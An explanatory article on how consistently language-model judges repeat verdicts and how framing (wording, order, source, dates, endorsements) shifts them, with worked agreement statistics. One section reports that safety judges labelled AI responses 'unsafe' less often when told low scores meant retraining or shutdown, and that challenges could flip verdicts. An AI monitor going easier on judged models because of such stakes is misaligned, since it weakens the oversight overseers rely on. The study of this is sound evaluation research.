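# Consistency under repetition and sensitivity to framing in the judgements of language models

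## What is the difference between repeating a question and reframing it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Developers and researchers also use these models to evaluate text, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". A model might grade an essay, pick the better of two answers, or read the record of what another AI system did and classify it as safe or unsafe. Anyone who relies on these judgements has two kinds of stability to consider. Consistency under repetition is whether the model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again. Sensitivity to framing is whether the answer changes when the prompt changes but the text being judged stays the same, for example when someone rewords the instruction, swaps the order of two candidates or mentions who wrote the text.

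Suppose an evaluator asks a model to rate a short argument for charging drivers who enter a city centre at rush hour. The prompt contains the argument and the instruction "Rate how convincing this is, from 1 to 10." She sends it four times and gets 7 each time. She then adds one line above the argument, "The author is a lobbyist for a toll-road company", changes nothing else, and sends the new prompt four times. Now every rating is 5. She could not have predicted this two-point drop from the first four ratings, even though they were identical.

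The example is invented, but Germani and Spitale (2025) ran the experiment on a large scale in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. They had four models rate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public-health topics, with and without a disclosed source, and collected 192,000 assessments.

The *judge* is the model that rates, compares or classifies. The *item* is the thing it judges, here the argument about road charges, and it stays the same word for word while other things vary. The *verdict* is the number, choice or label that the evaluator reads off the model's output. *Framing* is everything in the prompt around the item, including the wording of the instruction, the description of the task, the stated source and the order of presentation. A *setup* is one judge with one framing, one output format, one set of sampling settings and one means of access,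 such as a particular company's online interface. A *run* is one pass of a setup over the items, and a *repeat* is a second run with nothing changed. *Repeat agreement* is the share of items that get the same verdict in a run and its repeat, and *cross-framing agreement* is the share that get the same verdict under two framings.

The setup needs its own name because a model's name alone does not identify what produced a verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues that if two templates with the same meaning yield different verdicts, "the judge" is the model and prompt together. An *equivalent rewrite* is a new wording meant to ask for exactly the same judgement, though it may not succeed. One of the two templates in that preprint opens with "You are an impartial judge", while the other asks for a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds step-by-step instructions, which is arguably more than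 a change of style. Some changes of framing should change the verdict, since a lobbyist's interest may be relevant if the question is whether to trust a claim.

The two kinds of variation enter at different points in the machinery. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the likeliest. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, write the step as

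$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far, including the prompt, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A repeat starts from the same prompt with the same parameters and draws again. A reframing changes $x_{<t}$, and so may change the probabilities themselves. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token, which removes the deliberate randomness, though tiny rounding differences in the computation mean that even this does not guarantee identical output.

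How consistently a model answers a repeated question has little to do with how sensitive it is to framing. Suppose a model judges something "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "safe" is 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another. If the software samples from these probabilities, two repeats of the same wording disagree about half the time, yet both wordings produce almost the same mix of verdicts. If the software always picks the more likely answer, repeats always agree, but the two wordings always produce opposite verdicts.

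### Four invented judges

Combining the two properties gives four possible kinds of judge. In the table below, each rates the road-charge argument four times with no author named and four times with the lobbyist named as its author.

| Judge | No author named | Author named | Average without and with author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, framing-proof | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 and 7 |
| Steady, framing-sensitive | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 7 and 5 |
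| Erratic, framing-proof | 5, 9, 8, 6 | 8, 6, 5, 9 | 7 and 7 |
| Erratic, framing-sensitive | 5, 9, 8, 6 | 7, 3, 4, 6 | 7 and 5 |

An evaluator who only repeats the plain prompt cannot distinguish the two steady judges. One who only compares averages cannot distinguish the two framing-proof ones. Worst off is the evaluator who runs each prompt once. With the erratic, framing-proof judge her first pair of ratings would be 5 and 8, and the lobbyist would seem to add three points; had she happened on the second pair, 9 and 6, he would seem to cost three. With the erratic, framing-sensitive judge the first pair is 5 and 7, which has the wrong sign: the rating appears to rise, while the average falls by two. (The averages come out exact here because the ratings are made up. Four runs of a real judge this erratic would leave a good deal of doubt.)

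A single summary figure can hide the difference. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, describe two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. One chooses A or B with equal probability on every prompt, while the other always chooses A on half of the prompts and always chooses B on the rest. If two prompts are picked at random and each is run once, the verdicts disagree half the time for either judge. If one prompt is run twice, the first judge still disagrees with itself half the time, but the second never does. The preprint also reports that lowering the temperature of two real models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B-IT, made their repeated verdicts more consistent but increased the estimated dependence on the prompt.

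### Where the distinction comes from

Both ideas are much older than language models. Measurement theory separates random error, which scatters readings to either side of a value, from systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way. If a kitchen scale reads 20 grams too high every time, averaging a hundred weighings gives a precise figure that is still 20 grams too high. The line about the lobbyist has a similar effect on the steady, framing-sensitive judge, so repeating the question keeps producing the 5 and doesn't bring the score closer to the 7.

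The analogy is not exact, because an object on a scale has a true weight, whereas nothing in the example establishes that 7 is the right rating and 5 the wrong one. The effect of wording also depends on whether the evaluator uses the same prompt for every item. If she does, the prompt's effect on the ratings runs through the entire data set, but if she draws a new wording for each item, the effects partly cancel, much as noise would.

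Psychologists drew the same distinction when they asked how far to trust a test score. For test–retest reliability, they give the same people the same test twice and correlate the scores. For parallel-forms reliability, they write two versions of the test to one specification, with different questions, and correlate the scores on the two versions. In *Test "Reliability"*, Lee Cronbach (1947) distinguished a coefficient of stability, a coefficient of equivalence, one that combines the two, and a "hypothetical self-correlation", and warned that they are not interchangeable. In *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, Cronbach (1951) explained that a retest with the identical test after an interval gives stability, while two forms taken at virtually the same time give equivalence, and argued that the two should not both be called "reliability" without qualification.

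The classical measure closest to a repeat, though, is the "coefficient of precision", for which Cronbach saw almost no use. He took the name from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. The coefficient is the agreement one would find on applying the same instrument twice, independently, to the same subject with no time in between. It is hard to measure in people because they remember what they answered a minute ago. A language model that receives each prompt in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier answers, so an evaluator can measure the coefficient directly.

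Cronbach's reason for doubting that testers needed it also applies here. He argued that no practical problem concerns only the exact questions on a test, which are a sample from many that could have been used. Likewise, people usually want to know how convincing an argument is, rather than what rating it gets under one particular wording of the instructions. Repeat agreement treats the effect of that wording as part of the judgement, while cross-framing agreement treats it as error. This is a strong reason to test other framings as well as repeats, but the erratic judges in the table show that repeats are still needed. Feng and colleagues base their analysis on the statistical tradition that Cronbach and others later developed, which divides the variation in scores by source.

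### A third kind of inconsistency

Researchers studying language models draw a similar distinction under other names. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) define randomness inconsistency as different responses to the same prompt over several trials, and paraphrase inconsistency as different responses when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. They add a third kind, prompt-reverse inconsistency, in which a model gives incompatible answers to "Which are the correct answers?" and "Which are the incorrect answers?"

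Their example is a question about the greatest whole number $n$ for which $101n^2$ is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, lettered A to E. Asked for the correct answers, GPT-4 gave C, which is right. Asked for the incorrect ones, it gave C, D and E. Option C was therefore both correct and incorrect, and A and B were neither. To score such cases Ahn and Yin take the set of answers that the model named as correct, $A_{\text{direct}}$, and compare it with the set left over from all options $A$ after removing those it named as incorrect, $A_{\text{reverse}}$:

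$$\text{score} = 1 - F1(A_{\text{direct}},\, A \setminus A_{\text{reverse}})$$

F1 measures the overlap of two sets, from 0 for no shared members to 1 for identical sets. In the example, the sets {C} and {A, B} share no members, so F1 is 0 and the inconsistency score is 1, the maximum.

Over three collections of mathematical and scientific problems, the average score ranged from about 40 per cent for GPT-4 to about 80 per cent for Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the six models tested. All six date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. More relevant here, the scores changed little on repetition. Five runs of GPT-4 on one collection gave a mean of 38.66 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.29, and three wordings gave between 37.2 and 38.8. Rewording sometimes had a larger effect, nearly ten points for Mixtral on another collection, but the scores mostly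 held steady. Because each score is a rate over thousands of problems, its stability does not show that the same problems produce the contradiction every time.

The reversed question changes the framing but is not an equivalent rewrite, because a consistent judge must answer it with the options it did not choose the first time. Some of the inconsistency may come from misreading the word "incorrect" rather than from the judgement itself. Across the six models, the scores correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate test of reading negations, and adding a sentence explaining what "incorrect options" meant lowered GPT-4's score. This explanation is plausible, though six models are few for a correlation.

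Ahn and Yin's comparison of the three kinds is less reliable than their definitions. They measured randomness by running one prompt five times and dividing the number of distinct answers by five. For paraphrase, they ran five wordings once each and scored the answers the same way, so the paraphrase score also includes any randomness the model shows when the prompt is unchanged.

### High consistency beside low equivalence

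Psychological tests given to language models also suggest that a model can have one kind of stability without the other. Ye and colleagues report that models often reach high internal consistency on multiple-choice personality questionnaires, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8, but show low parallel-forms reliability, because small changes to the prompt shift their answers. Alpha, which comes from Cronbach's 1951 paper, is the average of the coefficients from every way of splitting a test in half, and is high when answers to different questions correlate.

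Alpha is related to the contrast between repeating and reframing, but it compares questions within a test rather than one run with the next. Many of the studies compute it by prompting one model to play a large number of characters and treating the results as a population, so a high alpha means that the answers to different questions rise and fall together from one character to another. Cronbach interpreted alpha as an estimate of how well two tests drawn from the same pool of questions would agree. The parallel-forms figures are probably low despite this because the "forms" in the model studies often differ in the order of the options or the phrasing of the prompt, and an alpha computed with those held fixed doesn't measure their effect.

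The pattern is also not universal. The review covers studies in which models gave stable answers about values across paraphrases and translations, and it finds personality tests generally more reliable than surveys of political opinion. The models in this literature were taking tests rather than judging other texts, which is another reason to treat the finding as suggestive.

### Stability and correctness

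Neither property shows that a verdict is correct. If careful readers would give the road-charge argument a 3, the steady judge that is unaffected by framing is still off by four points all eight times. Ahn and Yin found that GPT-4 had worse randomness and paraphrase scores than most of the open models, but those models often ignored the required answer format or stopped before giving a valid answer. The procedure for extracting answers returned a blank for each of these failures, and matching blanks counted as consistent answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that the value of consistency depends on how well the verdicts align with correct answers, how an evaluator combines repeated votes, and the penalty for leaving a case undecided. Checking that alignment requires an outside standard, such as an answer key or ratings by people who know the subject.

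## How is a model's agreement with itself measured?

Repeat agreement is simple to define but difficult to measure, because researchers must keep everything the same between runs and decide which verdicts count as equal.

### Sending the same request again

Repeated requests have to match exactly, including the labels on the answers. In an early version of Zhu and Zhang's preregistered study, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a model read partly worked arithmetic solutions and answered A or B to say whether each would turn out correct. The supposed repeat swapped the meanings of the two letters. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions to each task by the probability the model gave to "correct" and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The median was −0.63. Anyone who treated the swapped request as a repeat would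 have mistaken a large framing effect for noise.

The request must also reach the model. Some evaluation programs store the reply to each prompt and return the stored copy when the same prompt comes up again, which guarantees perfect agreement, so the evaluator has to turn this off. (Prompt caching is different. It saves some of the computation on the prompt, but the model still writes a new reply.)

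The model's version also matters, because a model name alone may refer to different weights next month. A careful evaluator therefore requests a dated version where the provider offers one, but this fixes only the weights. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, that the software around a fixed model can change and slightly alter the model's behaviour. Zhu and Zhang recommend stating whether the evaluator had only a model name, a version fixed by the provider, or a self-hosted copy with recorded weights, software and hardware.

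For every call, Zhu and Zhang logged the exact request, the raw reply, the time, the model name the service returned, the reason the output stopped and the number of retries. They also tested whether each service applied its settings, and some didn't. One provider rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6, and one model exceeded a documented limit on output length 39-fold.

Refusals, cut-off replies and outputs that the evaluator's program can't parse need their own category. In one of Zhu and Zhang's tests, repeat agreement was 0.987 among well-formed replies but 0.928 when malformed ones counted as disagreements. Counting identical malformed replies as agreements can instead inflate the score. One request to a DeepSeek model produced the same malformed reply all ten times, which is perfectly repeatable but contains no valid verdict. It is safest to report the share of usable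 outputs, the agreement among pairs where both outputs are usable, and how often an item switches between a verdict and none. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests output format in a separate stage, at temperature 0.5 to provoke failures, and measures how stable verdicts are at temperature zero.

The number of runs needed depends on the question. Three may be enough to estimate average agreement over a large set of items. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried more and found no significant change. Checking whether a single verdict is stable takes more runs. If a judge labels an agent's record "unsafe" nine times in ten, three runs will all agree, hiding the instability, with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$. With ten runs, the probability is still 0.35.

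### Why a hosted model varies at temperature zero

Rounding differences can change a model's output even at temperature zero. They arise because a computer stores each number to limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding; subtracting first gives 0.1. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

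Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes this variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can determine how a graphics chip splits up its sums. The rounding in one user's request therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The lab disputes the common explanation that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time, and the calculations that a language model needs to produce text are repeatable in the same way.

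A tiny rounding difference changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely. When it does, all the later text follows from a different token, and a judge that writes out its reasoning first may reach a different verdict.

The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Zhu and Zhang tried it with an open model on their own hardware. Exact repeat agreement was 98.7 per cent while the server was quiet and 89.3 per cent with eight other streams of requests running, so the remedy did not fully work, at least with that model and software version. Load alone can therefore cause about as much instability as they found on commercial services, though the test can't establish that load is the cause there.

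Models differ in how much variation remains at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, attributes between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between repeats to its chosen temperature of 0.7, depending on which of 11 judges is used. A self-agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature at which it was measured.

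### The statistics, worked on eighteen ratings

Suppose a judge rates six summaries from 1 to 5, three times each:

| Summary | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Pairwise repeat agreement* is repeat agreement averaged over all pairs of runs. Here it is 0.67, because any two runs match on four of the six summaries. All three runs match on only three of the six, or 0.50, and adding runs can lower this share but never raise it. Some studies report this stricter figure, which makes their judges look less consistent than the pairwise figure would.

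*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the matches that two unrelated runs would produce if they had the same mix of verdicts. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each run contains one 2, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The chance of a match is therefore $(1/6)^2 + (2/6)^2 + (2/6)^2 + (1/6)^2 = 0.28$, and kappa is $(0.67 - 0.28)/(1 - 0.28) = 0.54$.

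*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of runs and can take account of how far apart two verdicts are:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings picked at random from the whole table. If every mismatch counts as 1, then $D_o$ is 0.33, $D_e$ is 0.76 and alpha is 0.56. If the distance is the squared difference in points, $D_o$ is still 0.33, because no two ratings of one summary differ by more than a point, but $D_e$ rises to 1.94 and alpha to 0.83. An alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which distance they used.

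*Within-item standard deviation* measures the scatter in points on the scale. Summaries A, B and F have no variance, while C, D and E each have a variance of 0.33. The average variance is 0.17, and its square root is 0.41 points. Averaging the six standard deviations instead gives 0.29, which understates the scatter. For numerical ratings, within-item standard deviation is often the most useful measure because a reader can compare it directly with the gap between two candidates' scores.

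*McDonald's omega* treats each run as a reading of one underlying judgement plus noise. If $\lambda_i$ is the strength with which run $i$ reflects that judgement, $\theta_i$ is the run's noise variance and the noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in another, then

$$\omega = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

Each run in the table has a variance of 1.1, and any two runs have a covariance of 0.9. Therefore, $\lambda_i^2$ is 0.9 and $\theta_i$ is 0.2 for every run, and omega is $8.1/(8.1 + 0.6) = 0.93$.

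Omega is so high because it describes the total of the three runs, in which some of the noise cancels. A single run is less dependable, and two runs of this judge correlate at 0.82. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) gives a real example of this gap between single and combined runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance in the scores that comes from real differences between solutions, was 0.75 for one rating and 0.94 for the average of five. Because there were only 20 solutions, the 95 per cent interval for the single-rating correlation was wide, from 0.59 to 0.87.

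Many researchers conventionally require a reliability coefficient of at least 0.8. Whether the hypothetical judge meets that threshold depends on which statistic the evaluator chooses.

### Constant judges and wide scales

A judge that answers "4" to everything has a repeat agreement of 1 and a within-item standard deviation of 0, but its scores don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. Kappa, alpha and omega are undefined for it because each formula gives zero divided by zero.

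If the judge then changes just one of its eighteen ratings to a 3, pairwise agreement is still 0.89, but alpha with simple mismatches is exactly 0, because random pairs from the table would match just as often. This is the reason to correct for chance. But the correction can also understate a judge's consistency. When a judge labels nearly every agent's record "safe" because nearly every record is safe, one or two changed verdicts may produce a poor alpha. Reporting the raw agreement and the mix of verdicts next to alpha lets a reader see which situation applies.

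The number of points on the scale also affects exact agreement. Suppose a judge's scores for one answer, out of 100, are spread evenly over 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. Two runs match a fifth of the time, and three runs match only 4 per cent of the time. If the judge reported bands of twenty points instead, every score would fall in the 61–80 band and all runs would match. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses a 0–100 scale with guidance for five such bands, and counts a response as consistent only if three runs give the same whole number. This is much harder than getting the same grade three times on a five-point scale, so percentages from the two scales are not comparable.

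### Results from open models

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) was an early attempt to measure self-agreement with omega. Small open models wrote five answers to each of 55 questions from three public test sets, which covered hard reasoning, reading comprehension and two-turn conversation. Three other small models then chose the best answer, 100 times per question at each of five temperatures, with only the random seed changing. Above temperature zero, omega lay between 0.42 and 0.80. At zero it was always 1, but Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" rather than evidence of reliability, because repeating one draw doesn't show whether other draws would agree with it. When the prompt contained the right answer and the judges only had to say "correct" or "incorrect", omega was about 0.99.

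The lower figures are difficult to interpret. An omega of 0.6 over 100 interchangeable runs would mean that two single runs correlate at about 0.015, so one verdict would hardly help to predict the next. This is hard to believe of models sampled at a temperature as low as 0.25, and the method is a more likely explanation. Omega is calculated from numbers, but the verdicts were letters from A to E that stood for answers in a shuffled order, and the formula was fitted to fewer questions than runs. The method also inflates omega, because two runs in which a judge failed to choose counted as agreement. The study is good evidence that repeats differed, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

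Haldar and Hockenmaier used larger open models and ran each three times at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the models judged whether each summary was factually consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie. The accuracy figures in the table are percentages for SummaC and give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

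| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run (mean ± SD) | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 79.2 |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.8. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of the MT-Bench comparisons, so its pairwise agreement was between 61 and 74 per cent. On MT-Bench, a tie counts as a smaller disagreement than a reversal. The two alpha columns therefore use different distances, and the drop from one to the next is only a rough guide. Giving the judges worked examples and telling them to reason step by step made almost no difference to their self-agreement on SummaC.

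The last column shows the paper's most quoted result. With sampling turned off, each judge gave identical outputs every time, but its agreement with the human labels fell. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that self-agreement trades off against performance, but the evidence for this is weak. The falls are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, none larger than the ordinary spread between single runs, and a judge without sampling produces only one set of verdicts, whose accuracy may be slightly high or low by chance. The gap is wider, 1.4 to 3.0 points, against a majority vote over three sampled runs, but the vote has the advantage of pooling three outputs. The results do support a weaker claim, that perfect self-agreement brought no gain in accuracy.

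Self-agreement can also be high. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa values between 0.89 and 0.97 for three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature 1. Fleiss' kappa is another chance-corrected measure of agreement across several runs. The models scored conversations on one criterion at a time, using a prompt that Khan Academy, an education non-profit, had refined over several rounds. The newer models and the narrower questions may each have contributed to the high agreement.

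### Near-ties, rankings and the passage of days

Zhu and Zhang's study ended when their judge failed two of the study's entry tests, and the two headline numbers measure different things. One is the Spearman correlation between the judge's rankings in a run and its repeat in the same session. Across 31 groups of four arithmetic solutions, the median correlation was 0.40, against a required 0.90. The probabilities behind the rankings changed by a median of only 0.007. But in roughly 84 per cent of the tasks all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the two closest solutions in a typical group differed by about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so even tiny amounts of noise could reverse their order. The 0.40 therefore reflects agreement on near-ties and is not a measure of how well language models agree with themselves in general.

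The other number, 0.78, is a rate of exact agreement. Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten candidate solutions, then resent 100 such requests, byte-for-byte identical, at least 24 hours later. The full ranking came back unchanged in 78 cases, short of the 99 they had required. Ten candidates can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so this is an extreme case of the wide-scale problem. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 cases, as did 98.6 per cent of the pairwise orderings overall. Zhu and Zhang advise matching the statistic to its use, so that someone who only needs the winner checks agreement on the winner. They also recommend measuring a judge's repeat agreement in a small trial before setting a pass mark, since no service they tested later could have met the one they had set.

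Differences between repeats made within minutes reflect sampling and short-term variation in server load, whereas differences between days can also reflect an unannounced change to the model or its software. An evaluator needs both kinds of repeat on the same items to separate these causes. Zhu and Zhang first described their 22 changed rankings as overnight drift, then checked by sending the 100 requests five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds. Median exact agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so the extra night made almost no difference. A second trial over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810. Models from four providers had within-day medians between 0.74 and 0.88, and agreement across days was again almost the same.

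These trials covered a few days in August 2026, with repeats hours apart, so they provide little evidence about drift over months and don't isolate what happens within minutes. In the five-day trial, within-day agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.825, and nothing in the logs predicted which day would be worst. Some services return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the deployment that handled a request, but it was little help in predicting agreement. OpenAI's service returned 19 different codes in one day, and pairs of replies with the same code agreed slightly less often than pairs with different codes. DeepSeek's code never changed, but exact agreement there was still only 0.88.

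## How is the effect of framing measured?

To measure a framing effect, an evaluator gives a judge the same items under two prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt is usually neutral or "blind", meaning that it leaves out the information under test. Because this matched design uses the same items for both prompts, a gap between the two sets of verdicts cannot be due to differences in the items' quality.

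Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether model judges become more lenient when the prompt mentions the consequences of a score. They assembled 1,520 AI-written responses, from good answers to plainly harmful ones. Three judges labelled each response, with its wording unchanged, "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts (standing instructions that precede the material). The neutral prompt only told the judge that it was a helpful assistant. Each of the others added one consequence, either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. On two collections of safety tests, these additions lowered the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest drop on these tests came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1,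 which labelled 33.1 per cent of borderline responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3 per cent under the prompt that mentioned release to millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues had expected that line to make judges stricter. They suggest that training has left models inclined to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But each addition also began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the purpose of the evaluation, while the neutral prompt had nothing in its place. Any extra paragraph might have had the same effect. A better control would be a passage of similar length and tone that mentions no consequences. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) includes a control of this kind, comparing a challenge sent after the judge's verdict with a neutral follow-up message. The judges were highly stable under repeats and neutral follow-ups, but a challenge could reverse their verdicts.

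Using one neutral run for several comparisons is also a problem. If the neutral run in Gupta and colleagues' experiment happened to be a little harsh, all three additions would seem to make the verdicts more lenient. Their overall significance test treats 72 comparisons as independent coin flips and counts ties as lenient. In their full tables, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The additions most likely did make the verdicts more lenient, but a second neutral run would have made the case much stronger.

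Matching also fails when verdicts are missing. On a third collection, the DeepSeek-R1 results for two types of response cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 items, and a 30-point drop in those results is based on ten verdicts. The evaluator should compare only items that have a usable verdict under both prompts.

When AI agents discuss a question, their comments can change both the answer being judged and the judge's rating of it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) therefore measures the two changes separately.

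### What evaluators change

Rewording an instruction can have a large effect even when its meaning seems the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary draft on using language models to label business texts, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of two online clothing companies and asked which was more likely to succeed. The original question began "From your viewpoint as an investor in this startup", and one rewording moved that phrase to the end. With 20 answers per wording, the model's preference for one company under this rewording differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from its preference under the other four wordings. Replacing "likely" with "probable" made a difference of only about 3 points, which could be chance.

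Noise probably doesn't explain the larger gaps. When Camuffo and colleagues sent one unchanged prompt to GPT-4o 100 times, the model's probability of choosing company A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, so two single calls could differ by 24 points. Averages of 20 calls vary much less. If the 100 probabilities followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 5 points, and two such averages would usually differ by less than 3. The rewording therefore changed the answer for this pair of companies, but 20 calls about one pair don't show whether it would do so for other pairs.

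Changing the task description had a bigger effect. Asking for the viewpoint of an environmental activist instead of an investor shifted the result by 69 points, and the results for the activist and the company's founder differed by 85 points. Camuffo and colleagues summarise their findings as shifts of 12 to 85 points from "minor design choices", but the 85-point shift comes from comparing an activist with a founder, who might reasonably disagree about a clothing company.

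Swapping the order of two candidates needs more care, because the letter attached to each candidate often changes with its position. When it does, a judge that answers "A" both times has picked a different candidate each time, so the evaluator has to compare the candidates chosen rather than the letters. Camuffo and colleagues found that all three models they tested depended on order to some extent, but the companies being compared swapped both positions and letters, so the test could not separate the two effects. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated them by varying order and labels in every combination. GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, rating how similar things were, showed biases towards both certain positions and certain labels.

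Researchers also commonly test framing by changing a text's metadata. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. The difference was 16 points for GPT-4o and 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Swapping the labels can show that a judge prefers one date to the other, but only an unlabelled version could show whether it favours texts labelled as new or penalises those labelled as old.

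Other people's opinions can also act as a framing. Camuffo and colleagues added a line stating that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or someone unknown "backs this model". The famous names shifted the result by about 13 points compared with the unknown one. Using an unknown name as the control separates the effect of fame from the effect of having any endorsement. However, the line didn't specify which of the two business models the person backed. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a cue that arises by accident in automated systems, where a judge's earlier score stays in the prompt when it rates a revised text. The study also tests the effect of presenting the text as a revision, since that alone might raise or lower the score.

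Some studies look for mentions of the cue in a judge's explanation or reasoning, but the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Marioriyad and colleagues found that most judges never mentioned the dates. Two judges often did when comparing factual explanations (Gemma 3 27B in 46 per cent of cases and Qwen3 235B in 57 per cent), but the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for words connected with the stated consequences and found none. The search may not have worked properly, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in so much writing about harmful requests.

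### Signed shift and changed verdicts

Evaluators can summarise a matched comparison in two ways. The *signed shift* is the average change in the rating, or in the probability of a verdict, with its direction. The *share of changed verdicts* is the proportion of items whose verdict differs between the two framings, which is 1 minus the cross-framing agreement. Suppose a judge labels $N$ records of AI agents' actions under two framings. If $u$ records change from "safe" to "unsafe" and $s$ change from "unsafe" to "safe", then

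$$\text{signed shift} = \frac{u-s}{N}, \qquad \text{share changed} = \frac{u+s}{N}$$

The following figures are for three invented judges that each label 100 records.

| Judge | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Signed shift | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 points | 10% |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 20 | −10 points | 30% |
| Judge 3 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30% |

Judges 1 and 2 have the same signed shift, although the framing changes three times as many verdicts for Judge 2 as for Judge 1. For Judge 3, the changes cancel out, so the signed shift is zero.

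The same thing happened in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. On a set of ordinary, mostly harmless questions, they had DeepSeek-V3 judge 80 responses of each type. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of "unsafe" verdicts:

| Type of response | Neutral prompt | Retraining mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4 | 2 |
| Flawed answer | 59 | 53 |
| Harmful text | 79 | 80 |
| Refusal to answer | 44 | 51 |
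| Total | 186 | 186 |

The overall signed shift is zero, but at least 16 of the 320 verdicts changed. The true number may be higher, because opposite changes within a row also cancel. The judge became more lenient towards flawed answers and harsher on refusals. Without a repeat of the neutral prompt, we can't tell how many of these verdicts would have changed anyway.

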